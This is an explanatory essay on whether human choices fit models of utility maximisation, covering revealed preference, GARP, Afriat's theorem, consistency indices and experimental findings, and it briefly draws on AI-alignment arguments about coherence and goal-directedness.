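# How far human choices fit models of utility maximisation and goal pursuit

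## What it means to say that a person maximises utility or pursues a goal

Utility maximisation is the standard account of choice in economics. On this account, a person ranks her options, a utility function assigns higher numbers to the ones she prefers, and she chooses the option with the highest number. Psychologists and AI researchers more often speak of goals. A person pursues a goal when she acts to bring about a result and would act differently if she no longer wanted that result. Writers on rationality switch freely between the two descriptions, although a person can fit one and not the other.

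The meaning of "utility" has changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists once largely agreed that people choose in search of pleasure, and utility was the amount of pleasure an option gave. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and wanted social scientists to use only rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Economists now use a utility function to summarise preferences, without having to assume that it measures any quantity in the mind.

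### A shopper who buys differently each week

A woman buys fruit every Saturday, apples one week and oranges the next. What would show that she is not maximising anything?

If a shopper buys apples one Saturday and oranges the next, the change by itself shows very little about her preferences, since prices may have moved. Economists start from revealed preference, which *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) describes as inferring preferences from observed choices instead of taking them as given. If she bought one basket when she could have afforded another, they infer that she likes the one she bought at least as much. Suppose that on the first Saturday a basket of apples costs $10 and a basket of oranges costs $8, and she buys the apples. A week later the prices are reversed, and she buys the oranges.

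Now there is a problem, provided that she always likes more fruit better than less. On the first Saturday she could have had the oranges and another two dollars' worth of fruit on top, which she would have liked better than the oranges alone. She took the apples anyway, so apples rank strictly above oranges. The same reasoning on the second Saturday puts oranges strictly above apples. No utility function can do both. (The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this reasoning to chains of any number of purchases.)

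Her choice in the second week could still be consistent with maximising utility. Her sister, who can't stand apples, may have come to stay, or she may have had enough apples the week before, or her tastes may have changed. But if some such explanation is always allowed, no series of purchases could show that she fails to maximise utility, and we learn nothing about her from being told that she does.

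### Preferences, utility and expected utility

A preference is a comparison in which a person ranks one option above another. Most of the theory rests on a few rules about which comparisons are consistent with each other.

| Rule | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, she likes one at least as much as the other | Between tea and coffee she has a favourite or likes them equally; "I can't compare them" is not an answer |
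| Transitivity | If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C | If tea beats coffee and coffee beats cocoa, tea beats cocoa |
| Monotonicity | She prefers a larger bundle of the same goods to a smaller one | Three apples and two oranges beat two apples and two oranges |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble leaves her preference between them unchanged | If tea beats coffee, a coin toss for tea or cake beats a coin toss for coffee or cake |

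Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks if a preference is a judgment. Many people could not say whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. If an economist instead defines preference by choice, completeness follows automatically, because a person who must choose will take something.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that a utility function can represent a person's preferences over a finite set of options if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. The numbers show only the order of the preferences, so assigning 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to cocoa represents the same preferences as assigning them 900, 2 and 1. The encyclopedia also explains that monotonicity is an additional assumption, which economists can state only because they describe options as countable bundles of goods.

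Knowing how a person ranks outcomes is not enough to compare gambles over those outcomes. Suppose one gamble gives equal chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives equal chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first gamble looks better because it averages 3, while the second averages 2.5. But if the numbers show only the order of the outcomes, we can replace 5 with 10 without changing that order, and the second gamble then looks better because it averages 5. Comparing gambles by their averages therefore requires numbers whose gaps, as well as their order, are meaningful.

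Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to give utility numbers meaning. Suppose someone likes a holiday in Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale, so it gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary (with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4), but once the two end values are chosen, her preferences between lotteries determine the others.

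The calculation already uses expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as a weighted average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For a lottery *L* with outcomes *O₁*, *O₂* and so on, and probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on:

EU(*L*) = *p₁*·u(*O₁*) + *p₂*·u(*O₂*) + …

For the holiday lottery this comes to 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

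Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a person's preferences follow this formula, for some choice of u, if and only if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and a further rule, continuity. Continuity means that if she ranks B between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. People tend to resist this when A is death and the prize is $10, though the same people will cross a road, at a small risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill. The "only if" half of the theorem matters for testing people because, as *there are no coherence theorems* points out, someone who breaks even one of the four rules cannot count as an expected utility maximiser.

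### What "as if" leaves out

These results are called representation theorems, and they describe the pattern of a person's preferences, whatever the reasoning behind them. An encyclopedia article also titled *Decision Theory* uses the standard wording that a person who satisfies the axioms evaluates acts "as if" she were aiming to maximise expected utility. She need not have that aim or calculate anything.

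A shopper could satisfy the rules without maximising anything. She walks along the shelf and, without comparing jars of jam with each other, takes the first one that is good enough, or the last one if none is. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) show that such a person's choices pass the usual consistency test if one collects everything she picks from the same set of jars under every possible shelf order. A utility function that gives 1 to every acceptable jar and 0 to the others reproduces these choices.

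Some economists, such as Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonymous in the standard approach (quoted in Hausman 2012). Hausman himself holds that preferences are states of mind and that choices also depend on beliefs. A student choosing a university, for example, acts on what she expects each course to lead to and on how she values the results. An observer cannot separate her expectations from her values by looking at her choice alone.

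Consistent choices don't guarantee that a person gets what they want. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a man who has a clear idea of what would make him happy but, because of some fault in his make-up, always picks the option that makes him least happy. His choices are consistent and maximise a utility function, but that function is the negative of his happiness, so it would be absurd to infer his well-being from his choices.

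### The money pump

Consistency guarantees little, but the usual argument for caring about it is that inconsistency costs money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a stamp collector who walks into a shop with stamp A. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers.

1. The dealer offers C for A. She prefers C, and pays 10 cents.
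2. He offers B for C. She prefers B, and pays 10 cents.
3. He offers A for B. She prefers A, and pays 10 cents.

She now has the stamp she came in with and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again.

The argument assumes that she can rank combinations of stamps and money, and that she will always pay some sum for the next swap, however many trades she has already made. A real collector might well refuse the fourth trade, in which case her willingness to pay does depend on the earlier trades. So the pump gives a sound reason to think that someone who keeps trading on cyclic preferences does badly by her own standards. Whether dealers can actually take people's money this way is a separate, empirical question.

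The argument also assumes that stamps are what the collector cares about. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2021) describes a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, so the airline could claim to have pumped her. She doesn't mind, because she wanted to visit Paris and then come home. Similarly, a collector who enjoys swapping stamps has paid 30 cents for an afternoon of it.

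### Why any behaviour at all maximises something

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, pushes this thought to its limit. He was arguing about AI systems, but nothing in the construction depends on what kind of agent it is. Step by step:

1. Describe a person's behaviour completely, as a policy: for every possible history of the world so far, it specifies what she does next.
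2. Let her preferences range over whole histories, her own actions included. Nothing in the axioms forbids this.
3. Write down a utility function that gives 1 point whenever her action is the one the policy specifies for the history so far, and 0 points otherwise.
4. By following her policy she collects a point at every step, and nobody can do better than that.
5. So she maximises this function. The argument used no fact about her policy, so it works for every policy.

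We can construct a utility function that is maximised by a robot that only twitches, or by an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Neither has a goal in any ordinary sense. Grace summarises the argument by saying that any observable behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, so being told that a creature does this gives us no information about what it will do, and in particular no reason to expect goal-directed behaviour.

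The construction is correct, but the function it produces is useless for prediction, because one can write it down only after learning everything the person does. Shah himself calls the constraint "vacuous". A later reply, *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), concluded that he was broadly right but that the matter was more complicated than he had suggested.

Grace accepts the first step of the argument but disputes the rest. Behaviour that is possible for a maximiser may still be unlikely, so learning that someone maximises can change what we should expect her to do even if it rules nothing out. Grace also denies that people are consistent just because an observer can invent a utility function that fits their behaviour. Two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one enjoying a chat and the other stuck because one partner wants to go to the mountains and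 the other to the sea. The cars look alike from the street, but only the second couple is in conflict, and that couple will probably drive off before long. Grace builds on this to make the contested claim that agents with conflicting preferences come under pressure to become more coherent.

Her point about the cars is a good one, and it applies especially to people, since they report what they want and notice when their wants conflict. But anyone who relies on it can no longer judge consistency from behaviour alone and needs independent evidence of internal preferences.

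Philosophers faced the same difficulty well before it arose in AI. In an example from the *Preferences* entry, Erna takes an apple when the bowl holds an apple and an orange, but politely takes nothing when the apple is the last piece of fruit. Her choices are inconsistent if the apple counts as the same option in both cases, because removing an orange she didn't want reversed her choice. They are consistent if "the last apple" counts as a different option from "an apple". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses to the worry that redescribing options in this way can rescue any preference. One is to limit which differences between options may count. The other is to accept that everybody fits and treat expected utility as a way of organising what people believe and want. The second response may be fine for philosophy, but it doesn't help anyone find out how far people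 fit, because it assumes that they all do.

### What has to be fixed in advance

The claim that people maximise utility has content only after someone has specified the options, the period over which preferences should stay the same, and the utility functions allowed.

If the options are baskets of fruit, the shopper's choices on the two Saturdays contradict each other. If the options include circumstances, as in "oranges when my sister is staying", no two weeks offer the same options, so her choices can't contradict each other. The choice of period matters in a similar way. Her tastes might reasonably stay the same over a month but surely won't over ten years, and if the period is a single purchase, there is nothing to compare it with. A utility function that gives every basket the same number makes her indifferent between them all, so it fits any purchases she could make. The monotonicity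 requirement is meant to exclude it. An economist who also requires the expected utility formula for gambles excludes many more functions, so the same choices may pass the looser test and fail the stricter one.

Describing the options takes some judgment. Two researchers can fairly disagree about whether the description of an orange should include the fact that the buyer's sister is visiting, but they must decide before seeing the purchases.

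### Three different claims about a person

Even when the options are fixed, a finding that someone maximises utility could mean different things. The *Decision Theory* entry notes that expected utility theory seems to require both that a person's attitudes be consistent and that she prefer the means to her ends. The theorems appear to merge these requirements, but there are many ways of being consistent, and perhaps not all of them amount to preferring the means to one's ends. When describing actual people, it is better to keep the two requirements separate and add a third, about ability.

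- Her choices are consistent: some single utility function, of a kind fixed in advance, fits them all. The evidence is a set of choices.
- Her action responds to the value of its outcome. To find out, change what the outcome is worth to her and see whether she still does it.
- She makes effective use of her abilities, meaning that she achieves a large part of what she could achieve on some stated goal. That takes a measure of what she can do as well as of what she does.

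Rubinstein and Salant describe someone who chooses consistently but has no real aim. He receives two job candidates' files in alphabetical order and takes the top one, candidate A's, without reading either. An observer would conclude that he thinks A is the better candidate, but if A were replaced by someone hopeless, he would still take the top file. His choices fit a utility function perfectly, even though he makes them without regard to who gets the job.

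Conversely, a person with cyclic preferences can pursue a goal even though no utility function fits her preferences. The *Preferences* entry has an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. A woman prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison she finds the other balls equally attractive. Suppose she crosses town in the rain to swap box 2 for box 1, but would stay at home if she heard that the red ball in box 1 had cracked. Her decision to go clearly depends on the value of the outcome.

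Some capable people don't try. Shah describes the extreme case, an agent that knows how the world will unfold and how to change it but never acts on that knowledge. A milder, human example is a translator who could finish ten pages a day but does two. She is consistent, since she always prefers an easy day to a productive one. Her work also responds to value, since she would do three pages for better pay and none if the client cancelled. How effectively she uses her ability can only be judged against a particular goal. She uses a fifth of it if the goal is to translate pages, but she may be using it very well if the goal is to have an easy day.

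Effective use can also occur without the rest. A commuter who drives to work by habit, a learned link from a situation to an action, may drive as well as he could on Monday, but on Saturday take the same road by mistake when he meant to visit a friend. Having cyclic preferences among Christmas ornaments would not make him drive any worse.

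## How to test choices for consistency and score the failures

Economists can test a shopper's consistency using only her receipts, which record the prices and the quantities she bought. Suppose on the first Saturday apples cost $1 a kilo and oranges $2, and she buys 2 kilos of apples and 4 kilos of oranges. On the second Saturday apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and she buys 4.5 kilos of apples and 1 kilo of oranges. She spends $10 each time.

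### The budget test

Each option is a basket, described only by how many kilos of each fruit it contains. We assume that her tastes stay the same over the two weeks and that she prefers more fruit to less. The test has four steps.

1. Work out what every basket would have cost at every week's prices.
2. Compare costs within each week. The basket she bought counts as "directly revealed preferred" to any other that would have cost no more, and strictly so if the other would have cost less.
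3. Join these comparisons into chains. If basket A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, even if no single week offers a comparison of A with C.
4. Look for a chain that leads back to a basket that was strictly cheaper than the one she chose. If there is one, her purchases violate GARP. If there is none, they pass.

| | Cost of the first basket (2 kg apples, 4 kg oranges) | Cost of the second basket (4.5 kg apples, 1 kg oranges) |
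|---|---|---|
| First Saturday's prices | $10 (bought) | $6.50 |
| Second Saturday's prices | $8 | $10 (bought) |

On the first Saturday she turned down the second basket, although it would have left her $3.50 in change, and on the second Saturday she turned down the first, although it would have left her $2. Her choices imply that she strictly prefers each basket to the other, which violates GARP.

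Longer chains matter because some conflicts don't show up when we compare purchases two at a time. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example with three goods. A consumer buys (1, 1, 2) at prices (2, 1, 4), then (1, 2, 1) at prices (2, 3, 1), then (1, 1, 3) at prices (2, 4, 3). The third purchase ranks the third basket above the first, which would have cost 12 when the consumer spent 15. The first purchase doesn't directly contradict this, because the third basket would have cost 15 when the consumer spent only 11. But the consumer also chose the first basket when the second would have cost 8 of the 11 spent, and the second when the third would have cost 8 of the 9 spent. Together, these two choices rank the first basket above the third, which contradicts the third purchase.

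### Afriat's theorem

If a shopper's purchases satisfy GARP, no further test is needed to show that they fit utility maximisation. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous utility function, one that rises as quantities rise, ranks each basket she bought at least as high as every other basket she could have afforded at the time.

The "only if" half is easy to prove. Such a function for our shopper would have to give each basket a higher number than the other, which is impossible.

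The "if" half is more surprising, because it produces a utility function out of receipts. The method is to look for two numbers for each purchase *t*: a utility *u* for the basket she bought, and a positive number λ for what an extra dollar was worth to her that week. For every pair of purchases *s* and *t* they must satisfy

*uₛ* ≤ *uₜ* + λₜ × (cost of basket *s* at week *t*'s prices − cost of basket *t* at week *t*'s prices).

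For the shopper's two receipts, this gives *u₂* ≤ *u₁* − 3.5λ₁ and *u₁* ≤ *u₂* − 2λ₂. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, so no numbers satisfy both inequalities.

Now suppose that on the second Saturday she had bought 2 kilos of apples and 6 kilos of oranges instead, again for $10. That basket would have cost $14 on the first Saturday, which was more than she spent. The conditions become *u₂* ≤ *u₁* + 4λ₁ and *u₁* ≤ *u₂* − 2λ₂, and we can meet them by setting both λs to 1, *u₁* to 0 and *u₂* to 3. From these numbers we get a utility function for any basket with *a* kilos of apples and *o* kilos of oranges:

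U(*a*, *o*) = the smaller of (*a* + 2*o* − 10) and (2*a* + *o* − 7).

It gives the first basket 0 and the new second basket 3. No basket she could have bought for $10 on the first Saturday gets more than 0, and none she could have bought on the second gets more than 3.

If a shopper's purchases pass the test, no further test of the same data can show that they fail to maximise utility, because the theorem holds in both directions. Andrews (2026) explains this in *Revealed Rationality*, which recommends such tests for language models. An economist who wants to test the shopper further can collect more purchase data or test a narrower claim, such as that the utility function has a particular form.

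Here the utility function may depend only on the contents of the basket and must rise as the quantities in it rise. Shah's point that any behaviour maximises something therefore does not apply, and two receipts can be enough to show that no such function exists.

### What a pass leaves open

Shoppers don't calculate the smaller of *a* + 2*o* − 10 and 2*a* + *o* − 7. We built that function to fit the receipts, and many others would fit them too. A person can also pass the test without comparing baskets. If she always spends half her money on apples and half on oranges, her purchases pass at any prices, because they happen to maximise the product of the two quantities.

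Passing a consistency test doesn't show that a person's tastes are sensible. Someone who spends every dollar on gin, whatever gin costs, gets a perfect result. Andrews stresses that satisfying the axioms doesn't restrict which objective the choices serve.

A consumer can also pass the test when she could have bought the same goods for less money. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, describe a consumer who buys one unit of each of two goods when both cost 1, and two units of each when both cost 2. He passes the test and spends 2 + 8 = 10. If he had bought the larger basket at the low prices and the smaller one at the high prices, he would have spent 4 + 4 = 8. Polisson and Quah think a consistency test should allow this, since the second purchase may have been for a festival, when people can reasonably want to eat well even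 if food costs more.

Passing a consistency test does not establish that tastes are stable, because whether the test detects a change of taste can depend on the prices. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, imagines a consumer with two selves, Hyde and Jekyll, who take turns to shop with an income of 1. There are three goods. Hyde spends 98% of the money on the second good and Jekyll spends 98% on the third. Hyde shops first, at prices (1, 1, 0.1). If Jekyll then shops at prices (1, 0.1, 1), the two purchases are badly inconsistent. If he shops at prices (0.1, 1, 1) instead, the same change of taste produces no violation. Jekyll cannot afford Hyde's basket at those prices, so his choice doesn't show which basket he prefers.

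Two years of receipts that pass a consistency test are consistent with one fixed set of tastes over those two years, but they do not prove it, and they are no evidence about the next ten years. Even over shorter periods, a single good result does not dependably show how consistent a person is. Nitsch et al. (2022) found low reliability in measures of this kind across eight datasets with over 1,600 participants.

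### Four ways to score a failure

GARP is a yes-or-no test, so a person with one small inconsistency in fifty purchases fails it, just like someone who contradicts themselves constantly. Hal Varian, who named GARP, argued that exact maximisation is not a very interesting hypothesis. We want to know whether people come close to it, and that requires a score.

The most common score is the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, which Afriat proposed in the early 1970s. To compute it, we shrink every budget by the same proportion and count a rejected basket as affordable only if it fits in the smaller budget. If we keep 90% of each of the shopper's budgets, she has $9 a week. The rejected baskets cost $6.50 and $8, so both are still affordable and the contradiction remains. Once we go just below 80%, the $8 basket drops out of reach on the second Saturday. We can no longer infer that she prefers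 the second basket, and the contradiction disappears. Her CCEI is 0.8. (At exactly 80% the $8 basket is still just affordable and GARP still fails, so strictly speaking 0.8 is the upper limit of the values that work and not itself one of them.)

Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed the money pump index in 2011. On the first Saturday, the shopper paid $3.50 more for the first basket than the second would have cost that day. On the second Saturday, she paid $2 more for the second basket than the first would have cost. A dealer who charged her those amounts for the two swaps would collect $5.50 and leave her with the basket she started with. The index divides that sum by her total spending of $20, which gives 5.5/20 = 0.275.

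To compute the minimum cost index, which Mark Dean and Daniel Martin published in 2016, we remove every contradiction by ignoring comparisons with the smallest possible total dollar value. Ignoring the $2 comparison is enough here, so the index is 2/20 = 0.1. The Houtman-Maks index, from 1985, is the largest share of her purchases that are consistent with each other. Her two receipts contradict each other, so we can keep only one, and the index is 1/2.

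Adding some consistent purchases shows what each score leaves out. Suppose the price of both fruits rises to $10 a kilo, and on each of the next eight Saturdays she spends $10 on half a kilo of each. She can no longer afford either original basket, so the new purchases add no contradictions.

| Index | First two Saturdays | All ten Saturdays | What makes no difference to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI (1 is best) | 0.8 | 0.8 | The size of the larger, $3.50 side of the conflict; the eight consistent purchases |
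| Money pump (0 is best) | 0.275 | 0.275 | The eight consistent purchases |
| Minimum cost (0 is best) | 0.1 | 0.02 | The size of the larger, $3.50 side of the conflict |
| Houtman-Maks (1 is best) | 0.5 | 0.9 | How much money is at stake |

If the first basket had cost $9.99 instead of $8 on the second Saturday, most people would call her mistake trivial. Her CCEI would rise to 0.999, but her Houtman-Maks index for the two Saturdays would still be 0.5.

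If the first basket had cost exactly $10 when she bought the second, her choices would still violate GARP. She could just have afforded the first basket, so she likes the second at least as much, while her first purchase still shows that she strictly prefers the first. But her CCEI would be 1, because shrinking her budget by any amount removes the contradiction. The money pump index would be 3.5/20 = 0.175, which registers the violation. Echenique cites work by James Murphy and Samiran Banerjee suggesting that such cases are less rare than one might think. Andrews proves that an experimenter can avoid them, for subjects who spend their whole budget, by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, which makes an exact tie practically impossible.

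The money pump index is hard to calculate when there are many purchases, because each cycle of contradictory preferences has its own value. Kader's three-good consumer has three such cycles, with values of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.2 and a mean of about 0.19. With 25 purchases, there are more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten alone. Researchers therefore often look only at short cycles. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses only pairs of purchases. Kader found a way to estimate the mean over all cycles by sampling, and tried it on supermarket data from 396 households that violate GARP. The results were close to those from cycles of four purchases or fewer, so leaving out longer cycles seems to make little difference, at least in data like these.

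### Does a CCEI of 0.8 mean that she wastes 20% of her money?

Most empirical papers treat the index as a measure of waste, according to Echenique, who found at least 70 papers that use it. He objects that "waste" has to mean the consumer could have got the same thing for less, and nobody has explained what "the same thing" is. It can't be the same utility in the ordinary sense, because no utility function fits her choices.

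Perhaps the 20% is what she could have saved on the same baskets. Echenique tests this idea on an example much like our shopper's. Our shopper could have bought both baskets at the second Saturday's prices for $8 + $10 = $18, saving $2. Or she could have bought each basket at the other Saturday's prices for $6.50 + $8 = $14.50, saving $5.50. These savings are 10% and 27.5% of her money, not 20%.

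Polisson and Quah defend the index by being more exact about what it measures. A rational shopper, they argue, should reach whatever level of satisfaction she aims at as cheaply as she can. This is an especially natural standard for supermarket data, which cover only some of the things people buy, since money saved on food is money for everything else. On their reading, a CCEI of 0.8 means two things:

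- Whatever well-behaved utility function we assume, there is at least one purchase where she could have done as well for about 20% less.
- For some such function, there is no purchase where she could have saved appreciably more than that.

We can check the first of these on our shopper. If she likes the first basket at least as much as the second, then on the second Saturday she could have bought the first for $8 and been no worse off, saving 20%. If she doesn't, then on the first Saturday she could have bought the second basket for $6.50, saving 35%. So we know she wasted at least a fifth of what she spent on one of the two days, though we don't know which day it was, what she likes, or whether she wastes a fifth of her income.

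Echenique accepts this wording, which he knew from an earlier draft of their note, and recommends it to other researchers. The two sides therefore largely agree on what the index means. Paweł Dziewulski offers a psychological interpretation, in which the index reflects how different two baskets must be before a person can tell them apart.

Echenique's objection to ranking people by their CCEI is harder to answer. Suppose Alice and Bob each have the same two sets of preferences, Hyde and Jekyll, and face the same ten budgets. Alice chooses as Hyde in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Alice is surely more consistent, but in Echenique's example both have a CCEI of 0.8, because one choice as Jekyll is enough to produce the inconsistency that sets the score. The Houtman-Maks index does separate them, because we need to drop only one of Alice's purchases to make the rest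 consistent, but five of Bob's.

Echenique gives a second example, with four goods, in which the CCEI rises as the two selves move further apart. Hyde buys only the first two goods and Jekyll only the other two. As each goes from splitting his money evenly to spending it all on one good, the CCEI rises from about 0.42 to 0.5. This example is less convincing because it depends on how the distance between the selves is measured. Echenique squares the differences between their spending shares, which makes the distance grow. But Hyde and Jekyll never buy the same good in either case, so one could just as well say that they were as far apart as possible all along. Echenique admits that his choice of measure is arbitrary, and the case of Alice and Bob doesn't depend on it.

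He advises reporting several indices side by side. Polisson and Quah point out that the CCEI is popular mainly because it is easy to compute, including for narrower theories such as expected utility. That is a good reason to include it, but it doesn't justify leaving out the other indices.

### How easy was the test?

A high score means little if almost any choices would have earned one. Suppose our shopper had $20 on the second Saturday instead of $10. She could then have afforded anything she could have bought on the first Saturday, and almost nothing that used up her $20 would have been affordable the week before. Her purchases would almost certainly have passed the test, whatever she bought. If we draw each week's budget as a line through all the baskets that cost exactly that amount, a violation is possible only if two of these lines cross. They rarely cross when incomes grow a lot and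 relative prices change little.

Economists compare people with a simulated shopper who chooses at random. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the idea to Gary Becker, who considered such consumers in 1962. In 1987 Stephen Bronars turned it into a measure of a test's power. His method is to pick a random point on each budget line, repeat this many times, and count how often the resulting choices violate GARP.

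We can calculate the test's power by hand for our shopper's two $10 budgets. A random basket from the first Saturday can be part of a violation only if it would also have been affordable on the second, which means it contains less than 3⅓ kilos of apples. It could contain anywhere from 0 to 10 kilos, so the chance is a third. By the same reasoning, the chance that the second week's basket would have been affordable on the first Saturday is a third. Both must happen for a violation, so the test's power is only 1/9, and eight out of nine random shoppers would pass the test that our shopper failed.

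One way to take this into account is to subtract the pass rate of the random shoppers from that of the real ones. Reinhard Selten suggested the idea in 1991, and Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford later applied it to purchases. If 95% of real people passed the two-week test, the result would be 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06, which is hardly impressive. If only 60% passed a harder test that 5% of random shoppers passed, it would be 0.55. A negative result means that real people passed less often than random shoppers.

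A test with high power against random choice may still have low power against other kinds of inconsistency. In Echenique's example with three goods, simulated random shoppers fail the test equally often under both pairs of prices, although Hyde's and Jekyll's choices conflict under only one pair. The simulation's results also depend on how we pick the random points, and real shoppers who chose at random might not spread their purchases evenly along a budget line.

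Selten's score describes a group and does not tell us whether a particular person is close to maximising. For individuals, researchers have mostly relied on cut-offs. Varian suggested a CCEI of 0.95, for what he admitted were "sentimental reasons". Others use 0.90 or 0.99. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, replace the fixed cut-off with a statistical test whose starting assumption is that the person chooses at random. It works as follows:

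1. Write each basket as a proportion, for example one part apples to two parts oranges.
2. Keep the budgets as they are, but shuffle the proportions among them, and scale each basket so that it uses up its new budget.
3. Compute the CCEI of every shuffled set of purchases, or of a large sample if there are too many.
4. Find the share of shuffles with a CCEI at least as high as the real one. If that share is small, reject the assumption of random choice.

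The test uses the proportions that the shopper actually chose, so we don't have to guess how a random shopper would spread her purchases. In one published example, nine purchases have a CCEI of 0.984, close to the maximum of 1. But 2.49% of the 362,880 possible shuffles score at least as high, so we can reject random choice at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

Our shopper's two receipts allow only one other arrangement, in which she buys in the second week's proportions on the first Saturday and in the first week's on the second. That arrangement passes with a CCEI of 1, so every arrangement scores at least as well as her real purchases, and there is no evidence against random choice. Two receipts can never provide such evidence, because her real purchases are one of only two arrangements, and the share scoring at least as well as they do can't fall below a half. The test improves quickly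 with more data. Cherchye and colleagues simulated people buying two goods whose purchases satisfy GARP once 5% is taken off each budget. At the 5% significance level, their test rejected random choice for 2% of these people from six purchases, 44% from ten and practically all of them from twenty.

Some perfectly consistent people would still look random. A person who always wants two parts cereal to one part milk, whatever the prices, buys the same proportions every time, so shuffling changes nothing. Cherchye and colleagues exclude such tastes by assuming that more of either good is always better. They also describe a couple who take turns shopping at random, where one always buys two parts cereal to one part milk and the other buys the reverse. Each of them maximises a utility function, but their combined purchases count as those of a random consumer.

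## How people score in experiments and in supermarkets

Most people choose far more consistently than a shopper who picks at random, but the share who never violate GARP varies widely between experiments. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2010) tested 1,182 adults from a household panel representative of the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands.

Each person played 25 rounds online. In every round they divided points between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out only one of them, with equal chances. The exchange rate changed each round, so giving up a point in the first account might add two points to the second in one round and half a point in another. As in the fruit problem, people chose between two goods, here money in the first account and money in the second. The exchange rate is the relative price of the two goods, and a cautious person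 buys some of each. At the end the computer picked one round at random and paid it in euros.

The mean CCEI was 0.881, against 0.659 for simulated participants who chose at random. About 45% of the participants reached Varian's cut-off of 0.95, and 23% had no violations. In an earlier experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, 65% reached 0.95 but only 17% had no violations. The Berkeley group played 50 rounds, which gave them many more chances to contradict themselves.

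Scores also differed between groups. After adjusting for other characteristics, Choi and colleagues found that the CCEI was 0.033 lower for people on low incomes than for people on high ones, 0.026 lower for those with little education, 0.024 lower for women and 0.051 lower for the oldest participants. These gaps are small compared with the variation between individuals, as the standard deviation of scores works out at roughly 0.13.

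### Do consistent people make better decisions?

Members of the Dutch panel also report their wealth every year, so Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) could compare it with the consistency score of whoever handles the household's finances. Among households with similar incomes and family structures, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15.8% more wealth, or 19.2% if the person handling the finances was at least 35. They concluded that the score captures "decision-making ability that applies across domains".

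There is a good argument that the link between score and wealth reflects how well people make decisions. If a household has saved little, an outsider can't tell whether its members decided badly, wanted to spend the money early or had bad luck. The task rules out most of these other explanations, because people can score well whatever their taste for risk, everyone gets the same information and no one needs to know about finance. Leaving out education hardly changed the link with wealth, so the score is probably not just a stand-in for schooling. The link also changed little when Choi and colleagues (2011) added past income, risk tolerance and a personality test.

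But the panel had no measure of IQ, and people who are quick with numbers might both score well and save well. The influence could also run the other way, if people with fewer money worries find it easier to concentrate for 25 rounds. The main estimate uses 566 of the 703 households with usable scores and wealth data. Because it uses the logarithm of wealth, it leaves out 74 households whose debts exceeded their assets, and bad decisions may have done the most harm in those households. An alternative calculation in plain euros can include them, but the link between scores and wealth is then statistically weaker (p = 0.058).

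A person can also be perfectly consistent and still choose badly. Someone who puts everything into the second account in every round passes GARP, because she is maximising the money in that account. But if she takes 50 points in the second account when she could have had 100 in the first, she has swapped an even chance of 100 for an even chance of 50, which is a worse choice whatever her attitude to risk. Only 29 people almost always chose the same account, but many others made milder versions of this mistake.

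To catch these mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice, with the two accounts and their prices swapped. Since the accounts are equally likely to pay, someone who cares only about amounts and chances should be happy with the mirrored choices too. With them included, the mean CCEI fell to 0.733, and the share of people with no violations fell from 23% to 2%. Some of that fall was inevitable, because doubling the number of choices makes any test harder. The stricter score also did not improve the prediction of wealth, which casts some doubt on the idea of decision quality. Choi and colleagues suggest that it measures the same ability with more noise. That is possible, but a score that also penalises plainly bad choices might be expected to do better.

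### Children choosing snacks

In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry used a task that, unlike the token task, involved no chance or arithmetic. They gave children and students 11 pages, each listing three to seven combinations of bags of crisps and boxes of juice, and asked them to circle the one they liked best on each page. The participants could revise their answers, and then took home what they had circled on one of the pages.

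| Group | Choices involved in a violation, out of 11 | CCEI | No violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 years old (31 children) | 4.3 | 0.93 | 26% |
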